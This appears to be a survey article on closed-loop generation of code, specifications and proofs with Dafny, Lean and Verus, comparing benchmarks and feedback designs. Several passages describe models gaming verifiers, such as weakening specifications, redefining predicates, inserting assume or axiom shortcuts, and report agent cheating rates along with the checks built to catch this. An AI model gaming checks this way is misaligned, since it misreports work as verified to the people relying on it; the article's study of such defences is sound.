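# Generating code and specifications in a loop with verifier and execution feedback: design choices and where the loop helps

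## Programs, specifications, proofs and the tools that check them

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to establish that a program does what a precise description requires. The idea dates from the 1960s, when computer scientists such as Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra worked out logical rules for reasoning about programs. Writing proofs by hand takes so much work that formal verification was long confined to high-stakes components such as operating-system kernels and cryptographic libraries. Published projects often need three to ten lines of proof per line of code, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026).

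Large language models reduce the work of writing programs, specifications and proofs by drafting them. A checker can accept or reject a draft without a human reading it, and its result can go into the model's next prompt so that the model revises the draft. Researchers have reached conflicting results on how much this feedback helps, partly because their comparisons differ.

### What the model writes

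A task may require executable code, a specification and a proof. A specification is a formal statement of what the code must do, in a logical notation that a tool can process. A proof is the argument that the code meets the specification. In some languages the proof takes the form of annotations in the code that help an automatic tool find the argument; in others the author has to supply the whole proof.

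Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score models, differ in how much of the program, specification and proof they supply. HumanEval and MBPP consist of small Python exercises described in English. DafnyBench removes the proof annotations from 782 verified programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) removes them from 849 functions in real systems verified in Verus, a verifier for Rust. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) introduces LCB-Pro-Dafny, a set of 250 competition problems translated into Dafny specifications. The miniF2F benchmark contains 488 mathematics problems written as formal statements. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust, each with reference code, specification and proof, so that researchers can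 test a model on any part or on all of them.

| Task | Fixed | Generated | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code generation | English description | Code | HumanEval, MBPP |
| Specification generation | English description | Specification | Xie and colleagues |
| Proof annotation | Code and specification | Annotations | DafnyBench, Yang and colleagues |
| Verified program synthesis | English description and specification | Code and annotations | LCB-Pro-Dafny |
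| Theorem proving | Formal statement | Proof | miniF2F |
| End-to-end generation | English description | Code, specification and proof | Xie and colleagues |

These tasks differ widely in difficulty. The strongest of the ten models that Xie and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.51% of problems, a correct specification for 57.16% and an accepted proof for 13.82%. When it had to produce all three from the English description, with every part correct, it succeeded on 6.76%. Language models can reach much higher proof rates, though. On the system code of Yang and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, working as an agent that could run Verus while it worked, proved 797 of the 849 tasks, at an average cost of \$13.65 each.

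### A method that adds up the integers from 0 to n

Tan and Breen and colleagues both introduce Dafny with a version of this small method:

```
method SumTo(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0                   // precondition
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2      // postcondition
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n                       // repeat as long as this is true
    invariant 0 <= i <= n           // the counter stays in range
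    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2  // the total so far fits the formula
  {
    i := i + 1;                     // go to the next integer
    s := s + i;                     // add it to the total
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which must hold before each call to the method. The `ensures` line is a postcondition, which must hold whenever the method returns. These two lines are the specification. Whoever writes the body may assume the precondition and must establish the postcondition. Callers must establish the precondition and may then assume the postcondition.

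The loop is hard to verify because the verifier cannot tell in advance how many passes the program will make and so cannot follow them one at a time. It relies instead on a loop invariant, a condition that holds when the program reaches the loop and again after every pass. According to Dafny's official tutorial, the tool finds only the most basic properties of a loop on its own, so the programmer has to write the rest. Here the invariants are that the counter stays between 0 and $n$, and that the running total equals the closed formula for the counter's current value.

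Before the first pass, $i = 0$ and $s = 0$. The precondition gives $0 \le 0 \le n$, and $0 \cdot 1 / 2 = 0$, so both invariants hold. Now suppose that they hold at the start of some pass. The pass begins only if $i < n$, so the new counter $i + 1$ is at most $n$. The new total is

$$\frac{i(i+1)}{2} + (i+1) = \frac{(i+1)(i+2)}{2},$$

which is the same formula with $i + 1$ in place of $i$. Both invariants therefore survive the pass, and by induction they survive any number of passes.

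When the loop stops, $i < n$ is false, so $i \ge n$. The first invariant gives $i \le n$, so $i = n$. Substituting $n$ for $i$ in the second invariant gives $s = n(n+1)/2$, which is the postcondition. Dafny also proves that the loop stops, using a quantity that shrinks on each pass and cannot drop below zero. Here that quantity is $n - i$, which Dafny chooses automatically.

Both invariants are needed. With only `0 <= i` as the bound on `i`, the verifier can prove $i \ge n$ when the loop exits, but not $i = n$. Without the invariant on `s`, it can prove $i = n$ but has no information about the total, so it rejects the method even though the code is correct. Adding one line can therefore repair a rejected program without changing the executable code.

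### How the claims reach a solver

A proof obligation is a logical claim that the verifier must establish before it accepts a program. Dafny's guide to optimising verification lists the main kinds: each postcondition at the point of return, each precondition at the point of call, each loop invariant before the loop and at the end of an iteration, and the safety of operations such as division and array access. To prove an obligation, the verifier may assume certain facts, such as the loop invariants at the start of an iteration.

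Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025), in *MINIF2F-DAFNY*, describe the route from there. Dafny translates the annotated program into Boogie, an intermediate language for verification. Boogie then works backwards through the code, from the condition that must hold at the end to the weakest precondition, the least that must hold at the start. For an assignment this amounts to substitution. After the loop body, $s = i(i+1)/2$ must hold. Before `s := s + i`, that requirement reads $s + i = i(i+1)/2$. Before `i := i + 1`, it reads $s + i + 1 = (i+1)(i+2)/2$. The obligation is that the facts available at the start of a pass imply this last equation:

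$$0 \le i \le n \;\wedge\; s = \tfrac{i(i+1)}{2} \;\wedge\; i < n \;\Rightarrow\; s + i + 1 = \tfrac{(i+1)(i+2)}{2}$$

In general notation the claim is $P \Rightarrow wp(S, Q)$, for a precondition $P$, code $S$ and postcondition $Q$.

Dafny passes the claim to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, usually Microsoft's Z3, which reasons automatically about formulas over integers, arrays and the like. The solver looks for values that make a formula true, but the verifier needs to know whether the claim is true for all values. The verifier therefore submits the claim's negation, because, as Microsoft's *Propositional Logic* explains, a formula is always true exactly when its negation has no solution. Microsoft's *Basic Commands* gives the three possible answers. `unsat` means that no values violate the claim, so it is proved. `sat` means that some values do, so the claim is refuted,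 and the solver can output those values as a counterexample. `unknown` means that the solver could not decide. The solver may also run out of time.

A refutation shows that a proof obligation does not hold, but the program may still be correct. For example, without the summing method's invariant on `s`, the values $n = 3$, $i = 3$, $s = 100$ satisfy every fact still available to the verifier and violate the postcondition, but no run of the method reaches that state.

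Undecided obligations are common partly because no algorithm can settle every claim that multiplies variables together. Z3 relies on heuristics for such claims and, according to Dafny's guide, frequently fails to reach an answer. Heavy use of quantifiers ("for all", "there exists") has the same effect. Results can also change after a trivial edit such as renaming a definition, because names and ordering influence the solver's search. A timeout is therefore weak evidence that the last edit was bad.

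### Lean and explicit proofs

In Lean, a proof assistant that mathematicians also use, a proof is an explicit object in a formal language, and a trusted core program called the kernel checks it. Dafny's solver leaves no proof to inspect. Lean users usually write tactics, which are commands that transform the current goal until nothing remains to prove, and Lean builds the proof object from them. When a tactic fails, Lean can display the remaining goal and the available hypotheses, which Bakšys and colleagues consider more informative than a failed Dafny verification.

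The drawback is that Lean proofs take more writing. One problem from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that $21n + 4$ and $14n + 3$ have no common factor above 1. Bakšys and colleagues stated it in Dafny with an empty proof, and Dafny's solver proved it automatically. The Lean proof they print beside it is a chain of explicit rewriting steps. Of miniF2F's 244 test problems, Dafny verified 95 with empty proofs, while `grind`, Lean's strongest solver-like tactic, proved 79. Dafny's extra automation may also suit language models. Tan cites a benchmark on which off-the-shelf models verified 82% of Dafny tasks, 44% of Verus tasks and 27% of Lean tasks. The tasks differ between languages, so the tools may not account for the whole gap.

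Dafny is convenient, but its users must trust its verifier and compiler. Both are large programs, and researchers have found soundness bugs in each, as *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) notes. A soundness bug in a verifier can make it accept a false claim.

### What a proof covers and a test does not

A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers. Suppose we replace the body of the summing method with `s := 2 * n - 1`. For $n = 1$ and $n = 2$ it correctly returns 1 and 3, but for $n = 3$ it returns 5 instead of 6. A test suite that tries only 1 and 2 passes this program. The verifier rejects it because verification covers every $n$ that the precondition allows.

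A proof covers only the properties in the specification. The specifications in LCB-Pro-Dafny define the correct output but generally don't limit running time or memory. Breen and colleagues translated their verified solutions into Python and ran the original competition tests on them. Of 75 verified solutions to easy problems, 32 passed, 39 exceeded the time limit, 4 ran out of memory, and none gave a wrong answer.

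A specification can fail to determine a program's output. Dafny's tutorial has a method for absolute values whose only postcondition is that the result is at least zero, so a body that always returns 0 satisfies it. A specification that rules out little or nothing is vacuous. A faithful specification means what the informal request meant. Xie and colleagues divide faithfulness into soundness, meaning that every correct program satisfies the specification, and completeness, meaning that no incorrect program does.

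### One attempt, many attempts and a fair comparison

In single-shot generation, the model makes one attempt from the task description alone. In a closed loop, it receives a checker's result on one attempt before it makes the next. An attempt that follows a failure is a repair if the prompt contains the failed attempt, its diagnostic (the checker's message giving the failure's location and kind) or both. It is a resample if the model starts again from the original prompt. Resampling until an attempt passes is not a closed loop, because it uses the checker's result only to decide when to stop.

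The arithmetic of resampling is simple. Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt solves a given problem. If attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.1$, pass@k is 0.34 for four attempts and 0.65 for ten. A benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all problems, so pass@k has to be computed for each problem before averaging. Two problems with $p = 0$ and $p = 0.2$ also average 0.1 per attempt, but their average pass@10 is only 0.45, because the first is never solved, however many attempts are made.

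Researchers estimate $p$ by drawing $n$ samples and counting the $c$ correct ones. Putting $c/n$ into the formula gives a biased result. *HLS-Eval* (2025) instead uses the standard unbiased estimator, $1 - \binom{n-c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$, which is the share of all groups of $k$ samples that contain at least one correct one. With two correct out of ten and $k = 3$, it gives 0.53, against 0.49 from the simple formula. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), which traces the estimator to OpenAI's paper on its Codex model, stresses that the samples must be independent draws. Repairs are not independent, since each depends on the failures before it, so experimenters have to score a loop by running whole chains of attempts and counting the chains that succeed.

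Any loop raises three separate questions: does the checker accept more outputs, do the accepted outputs express what the person intended, and does the loop do better than using the same budget for fresh attempts? The method that returns 0 as the absolute value of every number passes the checker but doesn't do what the person intended.

A large gain in acceptance doesn't show how much value a loop adds. The loop that Breen and colleagues built, with up to twenty attempts per problem, verified 56.4% of LCB-Pro-Dafny, while GPT-5.5 verified 11.6% in a single attempt. Some of that gain could come from the extra attempts alone. If every problem had the same chance of success on each attempt, $p = 0.116$, twenty fresh attempts without feedback would solve more than 90% of them. If the model always solved the same 11.6% and never the others, the extra attempts would add nothing. Finding out how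 much they add requires running twenty fresh attempts per problem.

*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) compared repairing failed Lean proofs with making fresh attempts, using up to 64 attempts on each of eleven hard problems. For the model Qwen3.6-27B, adding the matching compiler errors to a history of failed proofs raised repair's success rate by 21.8 percentage points, to 44.5%. Fresh attempts reached 62.8%, although with so few problems the uncertainty interval for the difference just includes zero. Comparing equal numbers of attempts also ignores prompt length, which averaged about 9,100 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for repair and 115 for a fresh attempt. The two methods did equally well only when Li and Li left out prompt tokens and compared them at 20,000 generated tokens.

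## One complete loop, compared with a single attempt

Breen and colleagues' AxDafny loop gives a language model up to twenty attempts at a Dafny file and adds the checker's result on each failed attempt to the next prompt. They adapted the design from a Lean prover that Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) built in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* to find out which parts of such systems matter most. Both systems have a model that writes the attempts, a set of checks, and a memory that carries information between attempts.

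### From a draft to an accepted file

Each round begins with a call to the proposer, the model that writes the file. Its prompt contains the original file, the name of the method or lemma to complete, and information from earlier rounds. The proposer returns a complete new file with the code and proof annotations filled in.

Because the proposer rewrites the whole file, it could produce one that Dafny accepts but that proves nothing useful, for example by replacing the summing method's postcondition with `ensures true`. Before running Dafny, AxDafny therefore extracts the `requires` and `ensures` clauses from the original file and the new one, and rejects the new file if an original clause is missing. It allows extra clauses, since helper methods and lemmas need specifications of their own. As Breen and colleagues describe it, this comparison would not catch an extra precondition on the main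 method. If the proposer added `requires n == 0` to the summing method, every original clause would still be there and the body `s := 0` would verify. The scoring program for their competition problems is stricter and forbids any weakening or rewriting of the given specification.

A second check searches the text for constructs that let a file skip a proof. An `assume` statement makes Dafny treat a claim as true, so `assume s == n * (n + 1) / 2;` at the end of the summing method would remove the need for invariants. The attribute `{:verify false}` turns verification off, `{:axiom}` marks a claim as true without proof, and `{:extern}` marks a declaration whose implementation Dafny does not check. If a file fails either text check, AxDafny returns the offending lines to the proposer.

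The verifier then checks the central claim, that the code meets its specification. When verification fails, AxDafny sends the proposer Dafny's diagnostics, which can include counterexamples.

A reviewer, another language model call, looks for shortcuts that a text search would miss. Suppose a sorting method has the postcondition `ensures IsSorted(a)`, and the file defines `IsSorted` elsewhere. The proposer could leave the postcondition alone and redefine `IsSorted` to be true of every array. The clauses would match, the file would contain no forbidden construct, and Dafny would accept it. The reviewer can miss such changes because it relies on a model's judgement. AxDafny accepts a file only if it passes all four checks.

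After a failure, the next prompt contains the previous attempt in full: the proposer's reasoning, its file and the feedback. It also contains a notebook of lessons from all earlier attempts. After every round, a separate model call rewrites the notebook, with instructions to keep the old lessons and add the new ones. This keeps the prompt short while preserving some information from older attempts. Requena and colleagues tested such a notebook on 100 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. Compared with keeping the last five attempts in full, the notebook led to 7% more proved theorems on average, at a 20% lower total cost.

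### Three rounds on the summing method

Suppose that the proposer's first file has the right code for the summing method but no invariants:

```
while i < n
{
  i := i + 1;
  s := s + i;
}
```

With no invariants, Dafny can assume nothing about `i` and `s` after the loop except that the loop condition is false. At the return, it has to prove

$$n \ge 0 \;\wedge\; i \ge n \;\Rightarrow\; s = \tfrac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

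The variable $s$ does not appear to the left of the arrow, so the claim fails for values such as $n = 3$, $i = 7$, $s = 50$. Dafny reports that it could not prove the postcondition.

In the second round the proposer adds `invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2`. Dafny can prove this invariant, and the obligation at the return becomes

$$n \ge 0 \;\wedge\; i \ge n \;\wedge\; s = \tfrac{i(i+1)}{2} \;\Rightarrow\; s = \tfrac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

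This fails for $n = 3$, $i = 4$, $s = 10$, where the postcondition requires 6. No run of the program reaches those values, but the available facts don't rule them out.

The third round adds `invariant 0 <= i <= n`, and the method verifies. Dafny can now derive $i = n$ at the return, and the postcondition follows.

| Round | Invariants | Facts about `i` and `s` at the return | Values that break the postcondition |
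|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $i \ge n$ | $n = 3$, $i = 7$, $s = 50$ |
| 2 | Formula for `s` | $i \ge n$, $s = i(i+1)/2$ | $n = 3$, $i = 4$, $s = 10$ |
| 3 | Formula for `s`, bound on `i` | $i = n$, $s = i(i+1)/2$ | None |

The same obligation fails in the first two rounds, so the error message is the same even though the second file is closer to a proof. A model given only the message might delete the invariant it just added. The counterexamples are more informative. In the first, `s` is unrelated to `i`. In the second, `s` has the right value for `i`, but `i` is too large, which points to the missing bound.

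### AxDafny's results

Breen and colleagues tested the loop on DafnyBench, where the model only has to restore missing annotations, and on LCB-Pro-Dafny, where it also has to write the program. The figures below are percentages of problems that passed verification.

| Benchmark | Model or difficulty | One attempt | AxDafny |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 68.5 | 92.7 |
| DafnyBench | GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 54.6 | 88.9 |
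| DafnyBench | GPT-5.5, low reasoning | 54.1 | 85.3 |
| LCB-Pro-Dafny | Easy (100 problems) | 13.0 | 75.0 |
| LCB-Pro-Dafny | Medium (100 problems) | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| LCB-Pro-Dafny | Hard (50 problems) | 4.0 | 28.0 |
| LCB-Pro-Dafny | All (250 problems) | 11.6 | 56.4 |

DafnyPro, which uses a hand-curated library of proof hints, had the best earlier result on DafnyBench at 86.2%, and scored 76.2% without the hints. AxDafny has no such library. Breen and colleagues give their budget as twenty attempts, but their DafnyBench comparison covers fifteen rounds, and most of the gain came in the first five. The loop also narrowed Gemini's lead over GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning from 13.9 points after one attempt to 3.8 points at the end.

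To build LCB-Pro-Dafny, Breen and colleagues had models draft specifications for competition problems from LiveCodeBench-Pro, then reviewed the drafts by hand. A language model compared each of the 250 specifications with the original problem and flagged 14 as wrong, including one that allowed the same object to be chosen twice. The team corrected all 14. They also tried programs that always return a constant or empty result on the 234 problems where this was possible, and none verified.

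On these problems the success rate rose steadily with more rounds, whereas on DafnyBench it levelled off early. It also varied widely by model. With the same loop on the easy problems, Claude Opus 4.5 verified 52%, GPT-5.5 at low reasoning 75%, Gemini-3.1-Pro 77% and GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning 86%.

The verified programs are often too slow to use. Only 32 of the 75 programs for easy problems passed the original competition tests. Of the 52 for medium problems, 6 passed, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. Counting only the programs that passed, the loop solved 32% of all the easy problems and 6% of all the medium ones. GPT-5.2 solved 90.1% and 52.1% on the public leaderboard for the original benchmark, where models write ordinary Python, though the two sets of problems may differ.

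Breen and colleagues attribute the slow programs both to the specifications, which generally don't limit running time, and to Dafny's translations of sets and maps, which can run more slowly than native Python. AxDafny's feedback doesn't cover running time, so the loop accepts a slow program as soon as it verifies. There are no runtime results for the single attempts, so it is unclear how much the loop increased the number of programs that both verify and run in time.

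### Feedback or extra attempts

A comparison between many attempts with feedback and one attempt without it measures two effects at once. Let $L_k$ be the success rate of a loop with $k$ attempts, $F_k$ the success rate of $k$ fresh attempts from the original prompt, and $F_1$ the success rate of one attempt. Then

$$L_k - F_1 = (F_k - F_1) + (L_k - F_k).$$

The first bracket is the value of trying again, and the second is the value of the feedback. Breen and colleagues measured $L_k$ and $F_1$ but not $F_k$, so we can calculate the sum of the two brackets from their data, but not either one separately.

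Repeated attempts without feedback could also produce the DafnyBench result. Suppose that 7.3% of the programs were beyond Gemini and that it solved each of the others with probability 0.74 on every attempt. One attempt would then solve 68.5% of the benchmark, two fresh attempts about 86%, three about 91% and fifteen 92.7%, which is AxDafny's score. Most of the gain would come in the first five rounds, as it did in the experiment. Real programs surely vary more in difficulty than this, and the feedback may well have helped, but the published scores and early gains don't show whether it did.

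Requena and colleagues estimated $F_k$ for their Lean prover from fifty independent proofs per theorem and found that the loop did better. Li and Li found the opposite tendency on eleven hard Lean problems.

### Coding agents on CLEVER

Coding agents have produced larger gains than AxDafny's. These are language models that can run tools, read the results and carry on until they finish or run out of time. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Lean benchmark of 161 problems, each of which starts from an English description. The model has to write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference, then write a program and prove that the program satisfies the reference. In the original evaluation, the best methods completed 1 of the 161 problems, with a limit of ten minutes.

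*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) compares three agents on the same problems: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with Kimi K2.5. The agents completed up to 59 problems by the benchmark's own criterion. The second half of the task is to write a program and prove it correct against the reference. Claude succeeded at this on 104 problems, GPT-5.4 on 105 and Kimi on 77.

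We can't attribute the jump from 1 to 59 to the loop alone, because Sosso and colleagues did not run the same models without Lean's feedback. The agents also had newer models than the original evaluation, tools for searching Lean's libraries, and an hour for each attempt (four hours for Kimi). Each agent got one attempt per task, but that attempt was a long loop. The median number of turns on proof tasks was 27 for Claude, 36 for GPT-5.4 and 83 for Kimi. In AxDafny's baseline, by contrast, a single attempt was one model response with no checking.

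With the same agent software and prompts, GPT-5.1 succeeded in 31 of 80 proof tasks on a random sample of 16 problems, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 52. A good part of a new loop's gain over an old system can therefore come from the newer model.

An earlier version of the study, *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, concluded that agents with the compiler in the loop are currently the most effective approach. Sosso and colleagues describe a preliminary experiment that gives this some support, using 32 CLEVER problems with correct specifications and programs. Numina-Lean-Agent, which is built on Claude Code, proved all 32. Claude Code with a set of Lean instructions proved 31, and Kimina-Prover, a model trained to write Lean proofs, proved 7. Kimina-Prover was not allowed to revise its proofs after seeing Lean's errors, and Sosso and colleagues say it might do much better if it were. It is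 also a different model from Claude, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of feedback.

Errors in the benchmark lowered the agents' scores. Sosso and colleagues found mistakes in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. In 15 of them, the specification uses "and" where it should use "if ... then", so the program has to make an input condition true instead of only handling inputs that meet it. For some inputs, no program can do this. On the 78 problems with a sound reference and no other defect, Claude proved its programs correct on 70, GPT-5.4 on 72 and Kimi on 53. When Claude wrote specifications with a guided prompt, it judged 157 of the 161 to be reasonable readings of the English but could prove only 56 equivalent to the reference. Some of the others failed because the reference was wrong, and some because the English allowed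 more than one reading.

### Forge and three robot controllers

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, built a loop called Forge for Java, which has no built-in verifier. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the controller for a robot, and Forge extracts formal models from the Java code and passes them to three checkers. Dafny checks the conditions attached to each change of operating mode. FDR4 searches the system's possible behaviours for deadlocks and endless internal cycles. The proof assistant Isabelle proves that every mode has a next step and that certain invariants hold. Forge turns each failure into an instruction about the Java code, such as adding a transition out of a particular mode, and Claude edits the code.

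Wei and colleagues ran the loop five times on each of three controllers, for a small ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. All 15 runs passed every check within two or three rounds, but none of the 30 single attempts (ten per controller) did. Forge derives Dafny's conditions from the Java code, so passing the checks does not establish that the controller meets the English requirements.

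This comparison is better than AxDafny's in one respect, because it includes ten fresh attempts per task and no run of the loop needed more than three rounds. For the ground robot, all ten fresh drafts had the same defect, a name that clashed with the reserved word `clock`. More samples help little when the model makes the same error every time, but one line of feedback can remove it. An extra line in the original prompt might have removed it too.

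The evidence from the leak-finding robot is weaker. All ten single passes failed to compile, but the loop runs on the same robot had no recorded compilation failures. In a further experiment, four of five first drafts compiled and passed every check before verification. Wei and colleagues describe a single pass as the loop's first round run on its own, but the first drafts differed so much that something else must have changed between the experiments.

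That further experiment tested whether the verifiers' feedback mattered or any repeated checking would do. Wei and colleagues hid the results of the three checkers from the model but still gave it feedback from compiling the code and extracting the models. All 15 runs ended with code that failed at least one checker, and Wei and colleagues concluded that verifier feedback drives the loop's success. But the restricted loop stopped as soon as the remaining checks passed, after one round in five runs and two rounds in ten, so the model did not get the same number of tries as in the full loop. The experiment shows that code can compile and still fail verification, but not whether a few more rounds without verifier feedback would have fixed the failures.

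### Changing the loop around the compiler

Comparing two loops that both use the compiler can show how much the rest of the design matters. Yao (2026) makes such a comparison on 423 Lean tasks in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, an MIT master's thesis. Each task gives a formal specification and leaves gaps for the code and the proof.

The older of the two loops gives the model five rounds. After the first round, the only history in the prompt is the last failed file and Lean's errors, and the model answers without a separate reasoning phase. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the tasks this way. Yao then built an agent that reasons before it answers, sees the whole conversation and can search Lean's mathematical library. With this agent, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the tasks in ten calls to the model and 95.0% in fifty.

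Both loops provided compiler errors, but the agent used the compiler less. In its first ten calls, GPT-5.4 submitted code about 3.5 times per task, compared with up to five times in the older loop, and made about 17.5 library searches. Its advantage at ten calls must therefore come largely from the reasoning, the searches and the longer memory. Yao added all three at once, so their separate contributions are unknown.

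Extra calls helped most on the hardest group, 62 tasks about arithmetic on very large numbers. GPT-5.4 had solved 20 of them after twenty calls, 42 after thirty and 54 after fifty, so stopping at twenty would have missed 34 of the 54 solutions. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller and weaker model, gained little from the extra calls, going from 8 solved tasks at ten calls to 11 at fifty.

Yao also tried replacing the single long conversation with a search over several approaches. One model managed a set of helpers, giving each different advice on finding the proof. In the first version, the helpers inherited the current partial proof but not the searches and failed attempts that had led to it. This version solved 67.8% of the tasks with GPT-5.4 and the same limit of fifty calls. Letting the manager resume a helper with its full history raised the rate to 81.8%, and letting new helpers inherit that history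 too raised it to 88.2%. The plain agent still did best, at 95.0%. The search did better on the large-number tasks at smaller token budgets, but the manager's interventions interrupted the long stretches of work that the hardest proofs needed.

The helpers' behaviour suggests why the history matters. In the 81.8% version, when a first helper failed, a resumed helper solved the task 38.7% of the time and a new one 17.9%. New helpers averaged 15.1 library searches and resumed ones 2.3. The manager probably chose to resume helpers that were already close to a proof, which would explain part of the difference in success. New helpers that inherited the earlier history averaged only 7.0 searches, but their success rate was almost the same, at 18.0%.

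## Planning the work and choosing what to repair next

Error messages don't determine how to divide the task, which part to start with, which of several errors to work on, or which draft to build on. AxDafny leaves nearly all of these decisions to a single model, which receives the whole file with its errors and rewrites it. Other systems use ordinary program code to make some of these decisions, or divide them among several model calls with narrower tasks.

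### A fixed pipeline and a general agent

Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the largest set of tasks. Their benchmark, VeruSAGE-Bench, has 849 proof tasks from eight Rust projects that experts had verified with Verus, including an operating system, a memory allocator, a storage system and a controller for the cluster software Kubernetes. Each task is one function, in a single file with all the code and specifications it depends on. The original proofs are removed. The average file contains 498 lines of specification, and the experts needed 54 lines of proof. Loop invariants make up less than 2% of that proof. Most of the work is induction, case analysis and choosing lemmas, which are claims proved separately so that other proofs can use them.

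Each model tried the tasks in two settings. In the first, it worked inside a general coding agent (GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, or OpenAI's Codex for o4-mini) with a short prompt that consisted mostly of rules against cheating. The agent could run Verus, search Verus's standard library, and run a checker for forbidden changes, such as an altered postcondition or a claim assumed without proof. It also decided when to stop. Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 cheated on 14%, 7% and 2% of tasks without the checker, and each cheated on less than 1.5% with it.

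The second setting was a pipeline called VeruSAGE, which adds about 15,600 lines of Python to an earlier system, AutoVerus. One step of the pipeline goes as follows:

1. Verus reports the errors in the current draft.
2. A selector keeps this draft or returns to an earlier one.
3. A planner, which is a model call, reads the errors and a log of all earlier attempts and chooses a specialised agent, for example one for induction, for case analysis or for arithmetic on bits.
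4. That agent proposes a small edit to the proof.

Program code narrows the options before the planner chooses. For example, it removes the agent that applies lemmas if the file contains none. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026), which tunes this pipeline's prompts, reports a total of 35 repair actions.

The selector sometimes has to accept a step that raises the error count. AutoVerus kept whichever draft had the fewest errors, but splitting one hard claim into three easier cases may be the right move even if it turns one error into three. VeruSAGE therefore lets case analysis raise the error count, as long as the original error disappears and the new ones lie inside the split. It requires the count to fall when an agent calls a specialized arithmetic solver.

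The pipeline stops when Verus accepts the proof, or after 20 steps or 20 minutes, whichever comes first. Each table cell gives the general agent's figure, then the pipeline's.

| Model | Tasks proved (%) | Minutes per task | Cost per task (US dollars) | Verus runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17 / 41 | 3.3 / 12.8 | 0.81 / 0.67 | 7.4 / 37.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50 / 56 | 3.7 / 12.7 | 1.30 / 0.52 | 6.4 / 13.7 |
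| Sonnet 4 | 64 / 58 | 9.2 / 7.1 | 6.65 / 1.72 | 10.9 / 30.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 81 / 67 | 7.2 / 6.9 | 5.61 / 1.47 | 10.4 / 24.1 |
| Opus 4.5 | 94 / not run | 15.3 / – | 13.65 / – | – |

The pipeline helped the weaker models and held back the stronger ones, and this reversal is not due to chance. With o4-mini, the pipeline proved 250 tasks that the agent missed, and the agent proved 45 that the pipeline missed. With Sonnet 4.5, the pipeline proved 28 that the agent missed, and the agent proved 142 that the pipeline missed. After seeing the Sonnet results, Yang and colleagues did not run Opus 4.5 in the pipeline, to save cost. The open-weight model Qwen3.5 behaved like the weaker models, proving 25% of tasks in the agent and 45% in the pipeline.

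A likely reason is that the pipeline supplies knowledge that weaker models lack. In the general agent, o4-mini's final proof still contained syntax errors on 38% of tasks and GPT-5's on 16%, compared with about 1% for the two Sonnet models. VeruSAGE includes a Verus tutorial and agents that repair syntax, which are of little use to a model that already writes correct Verus. The pipeline still makes such a model work in small steps, one error at a time. On one lemma from the memory allocator, Sonnet 4.5 needed ten pipeline steps to find a proof. In the general agent, it found one after three tries and two and a half minutes, adding 53 lines to the 52-line file.

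The pipeline also finished its proof of that lemma after the 20-minute limit, so the proof counted as a failure. Nobody ran the pipeline without the limit, and we don't know how many other proofs the limit cut off. The general agent had no time limit and spent nearly four times as much money per task with Sonnet 4.5, so part of its lead may come from the larger budget. The time limit probably doesn't explain the whole lead. With Sonnet 4.5, the general agent proved all 104 tasks from one library of logic lemmas, in 3.1 minutes on average, while the pipeline proved 83% of them. With an average that short, few of the agent's proofs can have taken more than 20 minutes.

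For the weaker models the stopping rule works the other way. The general agent lets a model give up, and o4-mini did so early. On the Kubernetes controller, the hardest project, it ran Verus 2.6 times per task and finished in about two minutes, while Sonnet 4.5 ran it 13.6 times. Overall, o4-mini worked four times as long in the pipeline. Some of the 24-point gain could therefore come from persistence, and the obvious control would be a general agent that could not stop early. The Qwen3.5 runs are a little closer to that control, because Yang and colleagues resumed a session up to three times if the model quit without writing a file. The pipeline still scored 20 points higher.

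The choice of projects may favour the pipeline too. Its designers interviewed the developers of the memory allocator and the storage system and studied their proofs before building the pipeline. GPT-5 gained 12 points from the pipeline on the memory allocator and 29 on the storage system, but it lost 18 on a key-value store. Sonnet 4.5 lost 6 or 7 points on the allocator and the storage system, and 21 on the operating system Atmosphere.

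Repeating the whole run helps about as much as some of these design changes. On 100 random tasks, three pipeline runs with o4-mini each solved about 40%, but together they solved 56%, which matches one pipeline run with GPT-5 but costs more. Changing the model within the same agent shifted the solve rate by up to 77 points, while changing the agent for the same model shifted it by at most 24.

### Who divides the proof

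In 460 of the 849 tasks, the human proof uses helper lemmas. The normal version of these tasks keeps the lemma statements but not their proofs, and the model may use the lemmas without proving them. So a person has already done part of the planning. The harder version removes the lemmas, and the model has to divide the proof itself.

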